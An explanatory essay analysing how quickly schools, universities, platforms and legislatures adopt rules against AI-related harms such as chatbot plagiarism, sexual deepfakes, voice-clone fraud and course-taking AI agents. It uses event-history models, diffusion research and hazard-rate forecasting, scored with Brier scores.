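Institutions that paid for a harm did not always respond much faster, though they should have more reason to prevent it. Most of the surveyed companies had a callback rule early on, but the rest adopted one almost as slowly as school districts added AI to their integrity rules. Districts lose no money when a pupil cheats. Platforms lost very little from fake nudes in 2018 and still banned them in eight weeks.

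Liability seems to affect enforcement more than rule-making. In the 2024 test, X acted on every report filed under copyright and on none filed under its own nudity rule. The platform and the pictures were the same, so size, staffing and public attention cannot explain the difference. This is the cleanest comparison in the eight cases, but it shows how fast a platform applies a rule rather than how fast it writes one.

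Large institutions have staff whose job is to write rules, and larger or more prestigious universities, schools and employers tended to do more or act earlier. The two largest school districts, New York and Los Angeles, are clear exceptions.

Research on American states is also divided on whether capacity matters. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across US States* examined 602 state policies over seven decades and found that measures of state capacity did not predict which states came up with new ones. *Regulating AI in State Governments* found that economic capacity and professional institutions drove the adoption of AI policy. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found only weak evidence that states with larger economies were more likely to pass AI laws, and no effect for legislative professionalism.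 Some of the disagreement may arise because inventing a policy takes different resources from adopting an existing one.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the school guidance of 35 states and Puerto Rico and found almost no link between what a state's guidance covered and the state's wealth, demographics or politics. For example, spending per pupil did not differ significantly between states whose guidance covered teacher training and those whose guidance did not (p = 0.48). But 33 of the 36 documents covered training, so the test compared 33 places with three and could have detected only a very large difference.

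The study also leaves out the 15 states that had published no guidance by the end of August 2026, so it cannot show which states acted sooner. Oregon published first, in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. The Illinois guidance, which Streator's high school was waiting for, is dated June 2026 and runs to 408 pages.

### Event history analysis

Parinandi and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, used a method that has been standard in research on state laws since Berry and Berry's *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990). Earlier researchers had explained a state's decision either by its own characteristics or by what nearby states had done. To test both explanations at once, Berry and Berry studied state lotteries, which 27 states adopted between 1964 and 1986.

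Event history analysis splits time into periods, in this case years, and follows every state that could still adopt the policy, a group called the risk set. New York adopted a lottery in 1967, so its record is 0 for 1964 through 1966 and 1 for 1967, after which it leaves the risk set. A state that had no lottery by the end of 1986 has only zeros but stays in the data, like the schools that had not acted in the example of the ten schools.

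Berry and Berry then estimated the yearly hazard:

hazard = Φ(b₀ + b₁·finances + b₂·election year + b₃·income + b₄·religion + b₅·neighbours + …)

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts any sum into a probability. The estimated weight on each bordering state that already had a lottery was about 0.25. For a state in an election year with poor finances, average income and an average share of religious fundamentalists, the sum is about −2.03 if no bordering state has a lottery, which gives a hazard of 2.1%. Four bordering states with lotteries add 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the sum and raise the hazard to about 15%.

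| Neighbours with a lottery | Hazard in the year after an election, average finances | Hazard in an election year, poor finances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 30.0% |

Berry and Berry read these figures as support for Mohr's theory that innovation depends on motivation, obstacles, and the resources for overcoming them. Under this theory, resources should do little for an institution that doesn't want to act. In the table, six neighbours add 28 percentage points when politicians need money and votes, and about 6 points when they don't.

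The support is weaker than it looks because the equation has no term for the interaction between motivation and neighbours. The widening gap comes from the shape of Φ, which is flat where the probability is near zero. Measured as a ratio, the effect of neighbours is larger in the unmotivated state, where six of them multiply the hazard by about fifty, compared with about fourteen in the motivated state.

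Mohr's idea still fits some of the AI cases. New York City had the staff to write a homework rule in 2023, but its chancellor wanted schools to explore AI. Hingham's committee approved an AI policy while the deepfake complaint was on appeal, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why the policy omitted deepfakes.

### Do institutions copy one another?

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) gives three reasons why organisations in the same field tend to become alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and contacts. Illinois's deadline is coercive pressure, and ACL's reference to ICML's policy looks like imitation.

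Xiao and colleagues found that universities were no more likely to issue a policy on ChatGPT when more universities in their country already had one, even though few institutions knew what to do about it in early 2023 and imitation should have been common. Parinandi and colleagues found the same for state AI laws between 2018 and 2022, whether they counted bordering states or states with similar politics. *Regulating AI in State Governments* also found no effect of geographic proximity.

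The lottery study suggests one reason. A state without a lottery loses money when its residents buy tickets in a neighbouring state, but a university loses nothing when another university publishes an AI policy first. Competition can even discourage a rule, as it does for voice-cloning services considering a strict consent check.

Copying may also affect what a rule says without affecting when it is issued. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations from one state's school guidance to another's, and 21 of the 36 documents cited at least one other state. Only eight of the citations marked an adoption, such as North Dakota's use of North Carolina's implementation roadmap. The other 53 pointed readers to the other state's work. On average, two states shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited, and states in the same region were no more alike than distant ones.

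The states borrowed more from national non-profit groups. TeachAI, an initiative that the computing-education group Code.org helped to launch, appears in 28 of the 36 documents. Wyoming reproduced TeachAI's model guidance word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. The similarity between the states' documents therefore comes mostly from shared sources, which is closer to normative pressure than to imitation of a neighbour. A similar process may explain why flagship universities settled on much the same rules.

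Legislators seem to copy even less. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 state bills, found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across US States* gives a reason to expect little influence from neighbours. It found that proximity was among the best predictors of adoption from 1950 to 2000, but that party alignment has been the strongest since. Party can't explain much about the adoption of sexual deepfake laws, though, because 46 states have passed them.

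Some of these null results may change as more data comes in. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) repeatedly estimated the same event history model for each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, adding a year of data each time. The estimated effect of neighbours varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy. It was statistically significant in at least one time window for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those it gained and lost significance as years were added.

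Parinandi and colleagues had only 27 enacted bills, some of them probably from the same states, so their result for neighbours falls in the range where estimates are unstable. The university study is stronger, with 126 dated policies, but it ended when only a quarter of the universities had acted, and late adopters may well have watched their peers more closely. The same caution applies to positive findings, including the one on search interest. Parinandi and colleagues also found that states were less likely to pass AI laws when inflation was high, but inflation was the same for every state in a given year, so that result is based on about half a dozen values.

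Current evidence shows that institutions borrow text for their AI rules, but not that they act sooner because their peers have acted. The best example of peer pressure on timing is Reddit's ban, which followed bans by four other platforms, but reporters had also been pressing Reddit.

### Rules on useful technology

Rules on ChatGPT changed direction much more than rules on sexual deepfakes. New York City, ICML and many teachers at St. John Fisher all moved away from their first bans. None of the platforms that banned sexual deepfakes in 2018 is known to have lifted its ban.

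Whether a tool has honest uses explains how long a rule lasts better than how soon it appears. Chatbots have such uses and nudify apps seem to have almost none, which is the usual explanation for why responses differ. But institutions responded to ChatGPT about as quickly as to anything else in the table. They then had to decide which uses to allow, a question that platforms hardly faced with fake nudes.

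Voice cloning is also useful, but it has not led to the same reversals. The FCC's ruling allowed cloned voices in calls from the start if the recipient had consented, so it did not need to be loosened for legitimate users. New York and ICML first banned the tool itself and later had to allow honest uses. Perhaps usefulness leads to reversals mainly when the first rule bans a tool rather than a particular use of it, though few of the cases can be used to test this.

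The bans of September 2026 complicate the explanation, because New York and Los Angeles restricted chatbots even though the tools were more useful than in 2023. The parents and teachers who objected were considering the effect on children, while district officials had been thinking about skills and teachers' workload. State guidance has a similar emphasis to the officials'. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of the documents discussed preparing pupils for work, and that none named parents among its contributors. A reversal is more likely when the people who write a rule disagree with those it affects about whether a technology is useful.

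### How far eight cases can go

The eight cases are not a random sample. They are well documented because reporters, courts or researchers took an interest in them, and that interest may also have sped up the response. Mallinson and Jansa note a similar bias in research on state laws, which mostly studies policies that many states adopted. An AI harm that no institution has written a rule about would not appear in the table.

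There are also eight predictors for eight cases, so a statistical model using all of them would fit the cases perfectly even if none of the predictors mattered. Several predictors also occur together. Large institutions attract more reporters, have more old rules to extend and are more likely to have had an incident on their premises, so the effect of one predictor can be mistaken for that of another.

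The choice of emergence date can change which institution looks faster. Congress looks like the slowest institution in the table when the count starts in December 2017. But if it starts in September 2023, when fake nudes of schoolgirls became international news, Congress took 20 months to pass the Take It Down Act and Radnor took 31 months to write its ban. Schools could reasonably object to the earlier date, since few had reason to think about celebrity videos in 2017.

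A quick rule may also have no effect, as the test of X showed. In a survey that Memon and colleagues cite, 35% of teenagers did not understand their school's rules on AI. There is some evidence that early action can work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared deepfake incidents, adjusted for media coverage, in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, bans and other events. Incidents fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok's ban in August 2020.

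The same comparison found that incidents rose by nearly the same amount (1.77) after Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors. The paper suggests that the contest encouraged people to find ways around detection. That is possible, but without a control group, the comparison can't separate the contest's effect from everything else that changed in those months. The same doubt applies to TikTok's apparent success.

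### A dataset that could separate the predictors

A better study would follow a random sample of institutions, including those that never act. School districts' rules on sexual deepfakes would be a good place to begin, because there are thousands of districts, many post their policies online, and archived web pages can help date them. For each month since September 2023, researchers would record whether a district had a rule that named the harm, and whether an older rule plainly covered it. Two people should judge the older rules independently, because those are the hardest to classify.

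Researchers would also need the date of any local incident, which is hard to get because schools keep such cases quiet. A confidential survey, checked against police records or Title IX complaints, would find more cases than news reports do. Knowing the month of both the incident and the rule would show which came first, something CDT's survey of teachers could not establish.

The model would be a monthly version of Berry and Berry's, here with log odds in place of Φ:

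log(h / (1 − h)) = aₜ + b₁·incident + b₂·press question + b₃·old rule + b₄·deadline + b₅·staff + b₆·peers

Here h is the monthly hazard, and aₜ is a separate baseline for each month. The baselines account for the school calendar and national news, which would address the main weakness of the university study. But they also prevent the model from estimating the effect of national attention, because every district experiences the same amount of it each month. The model could still estimate the effect of a story or a question about a particular district.

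The sample has to be large because adoptions are rare. In Massachusetts, 9 of 113 districts had a deepfake rule after about 30 months. At that rate, 500 districts would yield about 40 adoptions, but a common rule of thumb is ten adoptions per predictor, or 60 for six predictors. About 750 districts would be enough if the Massachusetts rate is typical. Testing whether incidents matter more in districts with more staff would require a larger sample.

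Dates alone would not show whether a rule works. For platforms, researchers can repeat the test done on X, using invented people and harmless posts. For schools, they could ask a sample of pupils who they would tell about a fake nude and compare the answers with the school's policy. That would also provide data for the last column of the table, which is mostly blank or censored.

Even a large dataset would leave some doubt about causes, since districts that hire a policy officer may differ from others in many ways. Researchers could reduce that doubt with an experiment that sends randomly chosen districts a ready-made deepfake rule and a short guide to adopting it, much as Campos and Singleton offered randomly chosen principals payment for answering their survey. If the districts that received the rule acted much sooner than the rest, drafting was a real obstacle. If they did not, the delay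 probably has more to do with whether anyone on the board thinks the problem is their responsibility.

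## Forecasting how fast institutions will respond to a new harm

A forecast of how quickly institutions will respond to a new harm can start from how quickly they responded to older ones. When tested on three sets of past data, the simplest version of this method came close once and twice predicted a much slower response than actually occurred. For AI agents that take whole online courses for a student, it suggests about a one-in-four chance that a typical American college will have a written rule naming them by the end of 2027.

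### A method in six steps

1. Define the event that will settle the forecast, including the institution, the deadline and what counts as a rule. After five months, 132 of the 500 universities that Xiao and colleagues checked had some kind of policy on ChatGPT, but only 34 had changed their integrity rules. If those average rates had held, 52% would have had a policy after 12 months and 16% a changed integrity rule.
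2. Choose a reference class, meaning past cases in which similar institutions faced a similar harm. Two or three classes are better than one, because the gap between them gives a rough idea of the uncertainty.
3. Estimate the monthly hazard, h, and include the waiting time of institutions that never acted. If h stays constant, the share with a rule after t months is 1 − (1 − h)^t. At 2% a month, that is 38% after two years.
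4. Adjust h for what is different this time, such as an old rule that already covers the harm or a legal deadline. Nobody has reliable multipliers for these predictors, so forecasters should write down each adjustment, with a reason, before they know the outcome.
5. Update h as the first incidents happen and the first institutions act.
6. Score the forecast when the deadline passes.

For the fifth step, a forecaster can treat the starting hazard as if it came from earlier observations. Suppose the starting hazard is 2% a month, and the forecaster is as confident in it as if they had seen one adoption in 50 institution-months. Three schools then adopt a rule in 54 school-months. The new estimate is (1 + 3) / (50 + 54), or 3.8%. A more confident forecaster might treat the starting hazard as ten adoptions in 500 months, and the same data would raise the estimate only to 13 / 554, or 2.3%.

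The usual score for the sixth step is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

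(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is largest for events that are about as likely to happen as not.

### How laws on cyberbullying and intimate images spread

American state laws are a convenient reference class because the number of states is fixed and the dates are public. Dasgupta's *Youth Response to State Cyberbullying Laws* (2016) lists the year each state passed a law requiring schools to act against electronic bullying.

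| Year | New laws | States without one at the start | Hazard | States with a law at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3 | 50 | 6% | 3 |
| 2007 | 7 | 47 | 15% | 10 |
| 2008 | 10 | 40 | 25% | 20 |
| 2009 | 7 | 30 | 23% | 27 |
| 2010 | 12 | 23 | 52% | 39 |
| 2011 | 6 | 11 | 55% | 45 |
| 2012 | 3 | 5 | 60% | 48 |
| 2013–14 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 48 |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 49 |

Half the states had a law within about three years of the first one. Montana, the 49th and last to act, passed its law nine years after the first. Legislators there had proposed anti-bullying measures in five of six sessions, and all had failed, according to the Associated Press's *Lawmakers to consider making cyberbullying a crime*. Alaska never passed a law of this kind, though it has penalties for cyberbullying.

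The states' hazard rose as more of them acted, as Kim's S-curve predicts, whereas the universities' hazard rose until March 2023 and then levelled off. Possible reasons for the rise among the states include imitation and publicity about young people who killed themselves after online abuse. The Student Press Law Center's *Bullying in the digital age* (2012) dates the movement for these laws to shortly after the death of Megan Meier, a Missouri teenager, in 2006. But three states passed laws that year, and they had probably started work on them before anyone outside Missouri had heard of her.

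Other researchers get different dates from the same laws. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2024) at Temple University found that a Colorado law was the first to cover cyberbullying, in 2005, while Dasgupta dates Colorado's law to 2011. The center also counted three states without such a provision in 2017, but Dasgupta lists one. The counts depend on whether a few words in a broader bullying law qualify as a cyberbullying provision. The starting date for measuring the response is also uncertain. Dasgupta's list of prominent cases begins with a suicide in 2003. Counting from then, half the states had laws after six years instead of three.

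The dates also don't show whether the laws worked. Dasgupta found that students in states with a new law became about 12% more likely to report being bullied at school. Victims may have felt freer to speak up, or bullying may have increased.

Laws against sharing intimate images without consent (NCII) had a much slower start. *Drafting an Effective “Revenge Porn” Law* (Franks, 2021) reports that only three laws could be used directly when campaigners began work. One was New Jersey's, cited in a later state bill as chapter 206 of the laws of 2003.

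| Date | States with an NCII law |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 |
| End of 2012 | 3 |
| 29 September 2015 | 26 |
| July 2017 | 38 |
| October 2021 | 48, two of them awaiting a governor's signature |
| 12 May 2025 | 50 |

*Privacy Is Fundamental, Right?* (D'Amico, 2016) gives the 2015 count, and *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (Franks, 2016) gives those for 2012 and 2017. South Carolina was the last state to act (South Carolina Public Radio, 2025). Its governor signed the law on 12 May 2025, according to the bill's history (South Carolina General Assembly, 2025).

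The last state adopted a law more than 21 years after the first, and it took about 12 years for half the states to adopt one. Nearly all the adoptions came after 2012. Between 2003 and 2012, states without a law adopted one at a rate of about 0.5% a year. Over the next 33 months, the rate was about 22% a year.

Part of what changed in 2013 was that a model statute became available. Franks, a law professor, drafted it that year, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the campaign group where she led work on legislation, later advised drafters in most of the states that passed laws. This fits the idea that a prepared text matters more than the shock. However, Franks is describing her own campaign, and more people were also sharing intimate pictures by phone in those years, so the demand for laws would probably have risen without her.

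### Testing the method on past cases

One can test the method by making a forecast for a past date, using only the data available then and holding the latest hazard rate constant, and comparing it with what happened.

| Case | Hazard held constant | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying laws | 2007 rate (15% a year) | 25 states by the end of 2010 | 39 states |
| NCII laws | 2003–2012 rate (0.5% a year) | Half the states after more than a century | Half in under three years |
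| University policies on ChatGPT | April 2023 rate (9.8% a month) | 69% of universities by 20 January 2024 | 68% of 60 leading universities |

The method failed on both sets of laws because it assumes that the future will be like the recent past, and in both cases the hazard was about to rise. The NCII forecast is the more worrying failure because the state counts up to 2012 showed no sign of that rise.

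The university forecast appears very accurate. At the end of April 2023, 75.6% of the 500 universities had no policy. If 9.8% of those remaining had adopted one each month, 37% (0.756 × 0.902⁷) would still have had none seven months later. The forecast is therefore that 63% would have a policy 12 months after ChatGPT's release, and 69% by 20 January 2024, when Jin and colleagues found policies at 41 of the 60 universities (68%) in their sample.

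Some of that success is luck. Jin and colleagues chose leading universities, which raises the share with a policy, but took equal numbers from six world regions, which lowers it by giving slow regions more weight. With only 60 universities, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the original 500.

Two things suggest the forecast was too high for those 500. First, the fast universities had already adopted policies, so the ones still without a policy were slower than average. In English-speaking countries, 51% had acted after five months, compared with 12% elsewhere. Holding each group's average rate constant gives 47% overall after 12 months, while one pooled average rate gives 52%. Second, the forecast used April's rate, the highest so far, which adds another 11 points. However, May and June might have been faster still, as more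 committees met.

Over longer periods, the same hazard rate gives implausible results. It implies that 90% of universities would have had a policy by the end of 2024, but 39% of respondents to the EDUCAUSE survey reported an acceptable-use policy on AI in 2025. That survey covers many ordinary colleges and asks about a narrower kind of document, so a rate measured on guidance at famous universities is a poor basis for forecasting rules at other institutions.

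A flat forecast also does poorly on the Brier score, where lower is better. Forecasting 69% for each of the 60 universities in Jin and colleagues' study scores 0.216, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though 69% was almost exactly the overall share. Forecasts that vary by region score better. For the 40 universities in Oceania, North America, Asia and Latin America, a flat 69% scores about 0.23, while forecasting 90% for Oceania and North America and 35% for Asia and Latin America scores about 0.14. The regional percentages benefit from hindsight, but the gap between English-speaking countries and the rest was visible in May 2023.

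### How good are forecasters at predicting AI rules?

Scored forecasts of when institutions will adopt AI rules are hard to find on forecasting platforms or in tournaments, so it is unclear whether experts or crowds would be more accurate than the simple calculation above.

The closest evidence is about forecasts of AI itself, and it is not encouraging. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They concluded that the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known to check how well calibrated its forecasters are. In the largest recent survey they cite, the experts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The earlier estimate was probably poorly informed,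 given how much it changed in a year.

Forecasts about rules should be easier to check, because many of them resolve within months, but judging a forecaster still takes a fair number of questions. A forecaster who says 70% each time and is right about the odds has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Individual scores vary so much that it would take about 80 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Questions about 80 colleges in the same month are not independent, since one news story could affect them all.

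Sarma and colleagues also explain why officials rarely use forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, which ask forecasters how likely the event is if something else happens and how likely it is if that does not happen.

### AI agents that complete whole courses

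An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks by itself. In early 2026, Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old entrepreneur, launched an agent called Einstein that connected to Canvas, the software many colleges use to run courses, according to an Inside Higher Ed article quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reported that Einstein's website said it would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join class discussions.

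Einstein AI soon disappeared, but this changed little. The historian David Hitchcock, in Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*, called it "simply a distillation" of what general-purpose chatbots and agents already offered students. Handing an agent a course login also differs from having AI write an essay, because the student never has to find out what the assignments were. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills therefore argues that more engaging courses will not solve the problem, and that educators should press AI companies for guardrails.

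In November 2025, months before Einstein, CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) set out a first system-wide response for California's community colleges. It warned that neither Canvas nor the colleges' own detection tools could identify or block AI agents. Some colleges had discussed going back to supervised or handwritten exams, but CVC worried that these would shut out working adults, disabled students and people who can only study online.

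A useful forecast is therefore about a typical college. To check it, researchers could draw 100 American colleges at random from those that teach whole courses online, and have two people read each one's public pages on the chosen date. They would count an official warning, guidance or block that names AI agents as a first response, and a binding, college-wide policy that names them as a formal rule.

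This forecast counts a rule only if it names AI agents, which is stricter than the usual test of whether a rule plainly covers the harm. Most integrity codes forbid unauthorised help, and there is perhaps an 80% chance that a given college's code already covers an agent that takes a whole course for a student. If those codes counted, there would be little left to forecast.

In the first five months after ChatGPT's release, universities issued guidance of any kind at about 6% a month, and CoSN's school districts adopted guidelines at nearly the same rate. Binding rules came more slowly. School districts added AI to their integrity rules at 1.9% a month, and the rise from 23% to 39% in EDUCAUSE's surveys also works out at 1.9%. These reference classes suggest starting a forecast at about 6% a month for guidance and 2% for binding rules.

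Both rates are probably too high for agents, for these reasons:

- far fewer people have heard of course-taking agents than had heard of ChatGPT by the spring of 2023
- an administrator who thinks the old code covers them has little reason to write a new clause
- a college that earns much of its income online may not want to advertise how easily a machine can pass its courses

On the other hand, many colleges now revise their AI policies regularly, and adding a sentence about agents takes little work. Halving both rates, to 3% and 1% a month, seems reasonable but is a judgement. Applying these rates from 30 November 2025 gives the "no major incident" figures in the table, rounded to the nearest 5%.

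| Chance for a typical college by | First response, no major incident | First response, after an incident | Formal rule, no major incident | Formal rule, after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 45% | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| 31 December 2027 | 55% | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| 31 December 2028 | 70% | 85% | 30% | 45% |

The "after an incident" figures are for a scenario in which a focusing event on 1 March 2027 triples both rates for a year. The event could be, for instance, a national news story about a college that gave degrees to hundreds of students whose AI agents had taken their courses. Past increases have varied widely. The universities' hazard rose more than fivefold between January and April 2023, while Hingham's deepfake case produced no deepfake rule in over a year.

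If there is a one-in-four chance of such an event, the overall forecast for the end of 2027 is about a 60% chance of a first response and a 25% chance of a formal rule. A legal deadline would raise the chance of a formal rule far more than a scandal would. A demand from the accrediting bodies that American colleges depend on would too, because it would reach the colleges that ignore the news.

The forecast should change once there are data. If the researchers drew their sample in June 2027 and found that only 20 of the 100 colleges had made a first response, the rate since November 2025 would be about 1.2% a month, well under half the assumed rate. Unless a major incident had just occurred, the forecaster should lower the probabilities for later dates too.

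### Planning around the delay

If institutions can't be made much faster, one option is to give them more warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first models with a dangerous ability and the wide spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer". Training the best models costs more and more, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for a task to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a laptop. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

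Toner has cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but the idea of a buffer also applies to smaller harms. At a hazard of 6% a month, a two-year buffer is long enough for 77% of institutions to act. At 2% a month, it is long enough for 38%, and a six-month buffer is long enough for only 11%.

Schools had nearly six years to prepare for sexual deepfakes, from the appearance of celebrity deepfakes on Reddit in December 2017 to the Almendralejo case, yet few had a rule when the pictures reached their pupils. A buffer like this does little unless somebody has the job of using it. Toner's examples of good uses, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment, all need an organiser and a budget.

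For some harms there is hardly any buffer. ChatGPT and ElevenLabs' cloning tool were released to the public almost immediately, so institutions learned about the capability and its misuse at the same time. Toner also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, the necessary changes may be too hard, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. She proposes lengthening the buffer through limited restrictions on release and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do.

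Some readers of Toner's post asked why society should not slow AI down instead. That would lengthen every buffer, if governments could agree on it. Trying to keep dangerous abilities from ever spreading is a different policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy, and was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. Toner similarly objects that a ban on a fixed level of ability must cover more and more people as the cost of reaching it falls, which makes the ban more invasive and less effective.

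*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what to do with the time. It distinguishes measures that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI that people already have. Adaptation can make the harmful use less likely (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the scheme also works for the three harms here.

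| Harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Criminal penalties for publishing them | Blocking known images by digital fingerprint | Removal within 48 hours, support for victims |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Fines and prosecution | Callback checks | Insurance, recovery of the transfer |
| AI plagiarism | Penalties in the integrity code | Supervised exams | Having the student redo the work unaided |

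Each cell can have its own lag. For instance, callback checks mostly predated cloned voices, while the federal removal duty came years after the first deepfakes. Forecasting only when institutions will "respond" mixes these lags together.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle: identify the risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it worked. They say that a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination hinder the last step. They also note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, which suggests that a better forecast might change little by itself.

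A fairer complaint about adaptation is that it moves the work onto people who did not create the problem. Teachers redesign courses and families agree on passwords while companies sell the tools. Mills similarly argues that colleges might have to abandon online learning because companies released agents without guardrails. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation alongside controls on developers, and they recommend that companies release powerful models in stages. Staged release would also give institutions a time buffer that they don't have now.

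### What breaks these forecasts

A forecast can fail because the harm changes before the rule arrives. New Jersey had the earliest law against nonconsensual intimate imagery, but a later bill proposed extending it to deepfake pornography. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a list of state laws, dates similar amendments to 28 November 2023 in New York and 1 November 2025 in Oklahoma. By the time South Carolina became the last state to pass a law covering real photographs, many other states were already amending theirs to cover deepfakes.

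States acted much faster in the second round. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, less than seven years after the first such laws in 2019. Amending a law is easier than creating one, which suggests that forecasts for new versions of an old harm should use past amendments as the reference class and assume a higher hazard rate.

Course-taking agents will probably change too. In 2027, a college might ban software that logs in to Canvas and completes a course. By then, its students might have switched to agents that do most of each assignment and leave them only a few clicks. A forecast could then resolve as a success even though the rule did not cover what students were doing. Defining the harm by the conduct, such as "work the student did not do", would keep the forecast useful for longer, but the two people checking each college would disagree more often.

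AI may also speed up the writing of rules. Sarma and colleagues had three language models do most of the drafting of their report, while people gave direction, checked facts and revised. A school board could draft a conduct clause the same way in an afternoon. If AI raised the monthly chance that an institution that hasn't yet updated its rules will do so from 2% to 4%, half of institutions would have updated in about 17 months instead of 34.

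The evidence so far points to a smaller effect from faster drafting by AI, because drafting seldom takes most of the time. The RAND report went through numerous rounds of revision, with comments from more than 20 people. Wyoming could already copy TeachAI's school guidance word for word, and Ohio's districts could adopt the state's model policy. New York City had a draft in March 2026 and spent the next five months on parents' responses to it. The proposed experiment of sending districts a ready-made deepfake rule would also help test this. If the rule did not make them act sooner, faster drafting by AI probably wouldn't either.
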